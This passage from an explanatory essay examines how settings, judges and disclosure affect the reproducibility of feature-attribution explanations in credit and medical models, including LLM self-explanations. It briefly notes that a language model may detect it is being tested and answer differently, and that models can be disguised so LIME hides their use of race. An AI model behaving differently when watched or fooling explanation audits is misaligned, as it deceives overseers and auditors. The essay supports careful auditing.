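The sentence could describe any of $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ calculations, even counting only two possible outputs, two scopes (one applicant or an average), two value functions and three plausible reference datasets. To reproduce the right one, a second analyst needs R1 to R5 and R7, along with the model, the applicant's record and the reference records. The other items help her decide whether to believe the result.

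A better report would be: "Interventional TreeSHAP gives income the largest share of the difference between this applicant's predicted probability of default and the average prediction for these 1,000 training records." This claim is narrower than "income mattered most", and it doesn't imply that a higher income would have got her the loan.

Even a report that covers all ten items can be hard to reproduce. In Sarpong and Commey's completed example for a credit model, the entry for R7 is "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true of the TreeSHAP calculation, but the 1,000 reference records are themselves a sample of the training data. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the average income of 1,000 random records will typically differ from the full average by about $30,000/√1000, or $950. The second analyst therefore needs the list of records or the seed used to select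 them. For R8, the example gives a cosine similarity below 0.1 between the attributions and those "under random weights". The model is an ensemble of decision trees, which have split points and leaf values rather than layers of weights, so she would also have to ask what the tester randomised.

The checklist also lacks an item for the software and its version, although different libraries and releases can return different numbers for the same method. It does not cover who made the explanation, whose question it answers, or how many other explanations the maker tried first. Those items would matter most to the refused applicant. Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for research authors and reviewers, and they offer it as a proposal.

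### The judge is a setting too

R9 calls for a score, and the score depends on who or what assigns it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a label in the corner of an X-ray, and a heatmap correctly highlights the label. A radiologist who marked the lung as the right answer would score the heatmap at zero, while a masking test would score it highly because hiding the label changes the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar gap on ERASER, a text benchmark in which people mark the words that count as evidence. Methods that do well on automatic measures often fail to find the words people marked.

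There is little direct evidence on how scores change from one human or model judge to another. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) warns that in experiments with people, details as small as the colours of an interface can lead researchers to overstate their evidence. Bai and colleagues built an AI system to check interpretability studies, which allows a rough comparison between a model and human experts. The system and the experts reported 138 failures between them, but only 67 were on both lists. Both assessed whole studies rather than single explanations, but a reader who saw only one list would have missed many of the failures on the other.

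Automatic scores also depend on settings. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) list normalisation, the similarity measure and the order in which a test masks features among the choices that affect results. They warn that researchers can adjust such parameters until they get the outcome they want. A report should therefore describe the judge as fully as the tool. It should state how many people judged the explanations, how the researchers recruited them and what they saw on the screen, or, if a model was the judge, its version and exact prompt.

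When a language model explains its own answer, the prompt is the main setting. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as a camera in two shops' listings, and score how much each word or field had contributed to the answer. They used ten datasets and three kinds of prompt, which were a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. When asked how they had arrived at their scores, different models gave largely inconsistent answers. Established tools that alter the input and rerun the model were more reliable, but they required many more calls to the model.

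A report that reads only "the model said the product number decided it" leaves out the questioner's wording and examples, and the level of detail requested. A model may also detect that it is being tested and answer differently, so the report should describe the conditions of questioning.

### What disclosure can't repair

Disclosure lets a second analyst reproduce a result. It also exposes mismatched settings. For example, tools A and B may have been set to explain different outputs or to use different baselines.

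Disclosure helps much less when the model has been manipulated. An owner can disguise a model so that LIME doesn't reveal its use of race. Even if the owner then publishes every LIME setting, a second analyst who uses them will reproduce the same false explanation, and the exact match might make her more confident in it.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent selective reporting. A bank can run 12 explanations, send the most convenient one, and describe it completely and truthfully. The checklist's evidence items allow similar selection, because one sanity check satisfies R8 and one measure of faithfulness satisfies R9. Measures of faithfulness often rank methods differently, so an author who tries several can report only the best result and still comply.

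The third problem is a method that doesn't fit the question. A bank can disclose every detail of a Shapley calculation and then use it to tell an applicant whether to raise or lower her income, even though complete and linear methods like this one can't reliably show that. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues more broadly that feature attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but give such different answers that they can't all be formalising the same concept. A reader who has the formula and its settings can see how a number was computed but may still not know what it means for the decision in front of her.

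Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise breast cancer, which reached 96% accuracy, and another on random labels, which reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, though this was a judgment by eye on a few examples. Readers could have told which classifier worked from its accuracy, but not from the full settings for the SHAP plots.

### Fixing the settings in advance and giving auditors access

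Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results, is a natural remedy for selective reporting. The bank would publish its method, parameters, reference data and library version before it received any applications, then use them for every applicant. In the earlier calculation, this would cut the share of applicants for whom the bank could hide the role of age from 93% to about 20%.

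The bank could still try all 12 setups on past applicants and register the one that reveals age least often. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the setup itself or by requiring results from several. The bank could also keep the registered setup and look for a model whose explanations reveal age less often. Bordt and colleagues ran an example for a typical person in the German Credit data, and fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. Registration would therefore have to cover the model as well, and the bank would need to register again whenever it retrained the model.

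Announcing the settings is risky when the owner might manipulate the model, because the owner then knows which tool to prepare for. The bank should therefore commit to its settings early, but an auditor should keep hers private until the bank can no longer change the model.

Access for independent auditors addresses more of the problem. At a minimum, an auditor could submit any application and see the decision and the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that this access makes the bank's explanations useless to her, because she can test the decisions directly. For instance, she could submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex the second time, which takes 2,000 queries. Computing exact Shapley values for a single applicant would take $2^{20}$ queries, or about a million, with the 20 features in the German Credit data. The paired test would miss discrimination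 through other features that stand in for sex, so she should also compare approval rates for men and women.

"Useless" goes a little too far, because the applicant still needs a reason for the bank's refusal, and an auditor might want an attribution to help her decide what to test. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they care that the auditor designs and runs the tests, which removes the bank's freedom to choose a convenient answer.

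If the auditor also had the source code and training data, she could check whether the bank had implemented its explanation method properly and retrain the model with other parameters. She still couldn't prove that a reasonable choice of model or reference data was wrong, and examining a system built by a large team might take more staff and money than she has. Where society won't accept any discretion by the bank, Bordt and colleagues think the only solution is to ban black-box models and use interpretable ones. They expect those models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.
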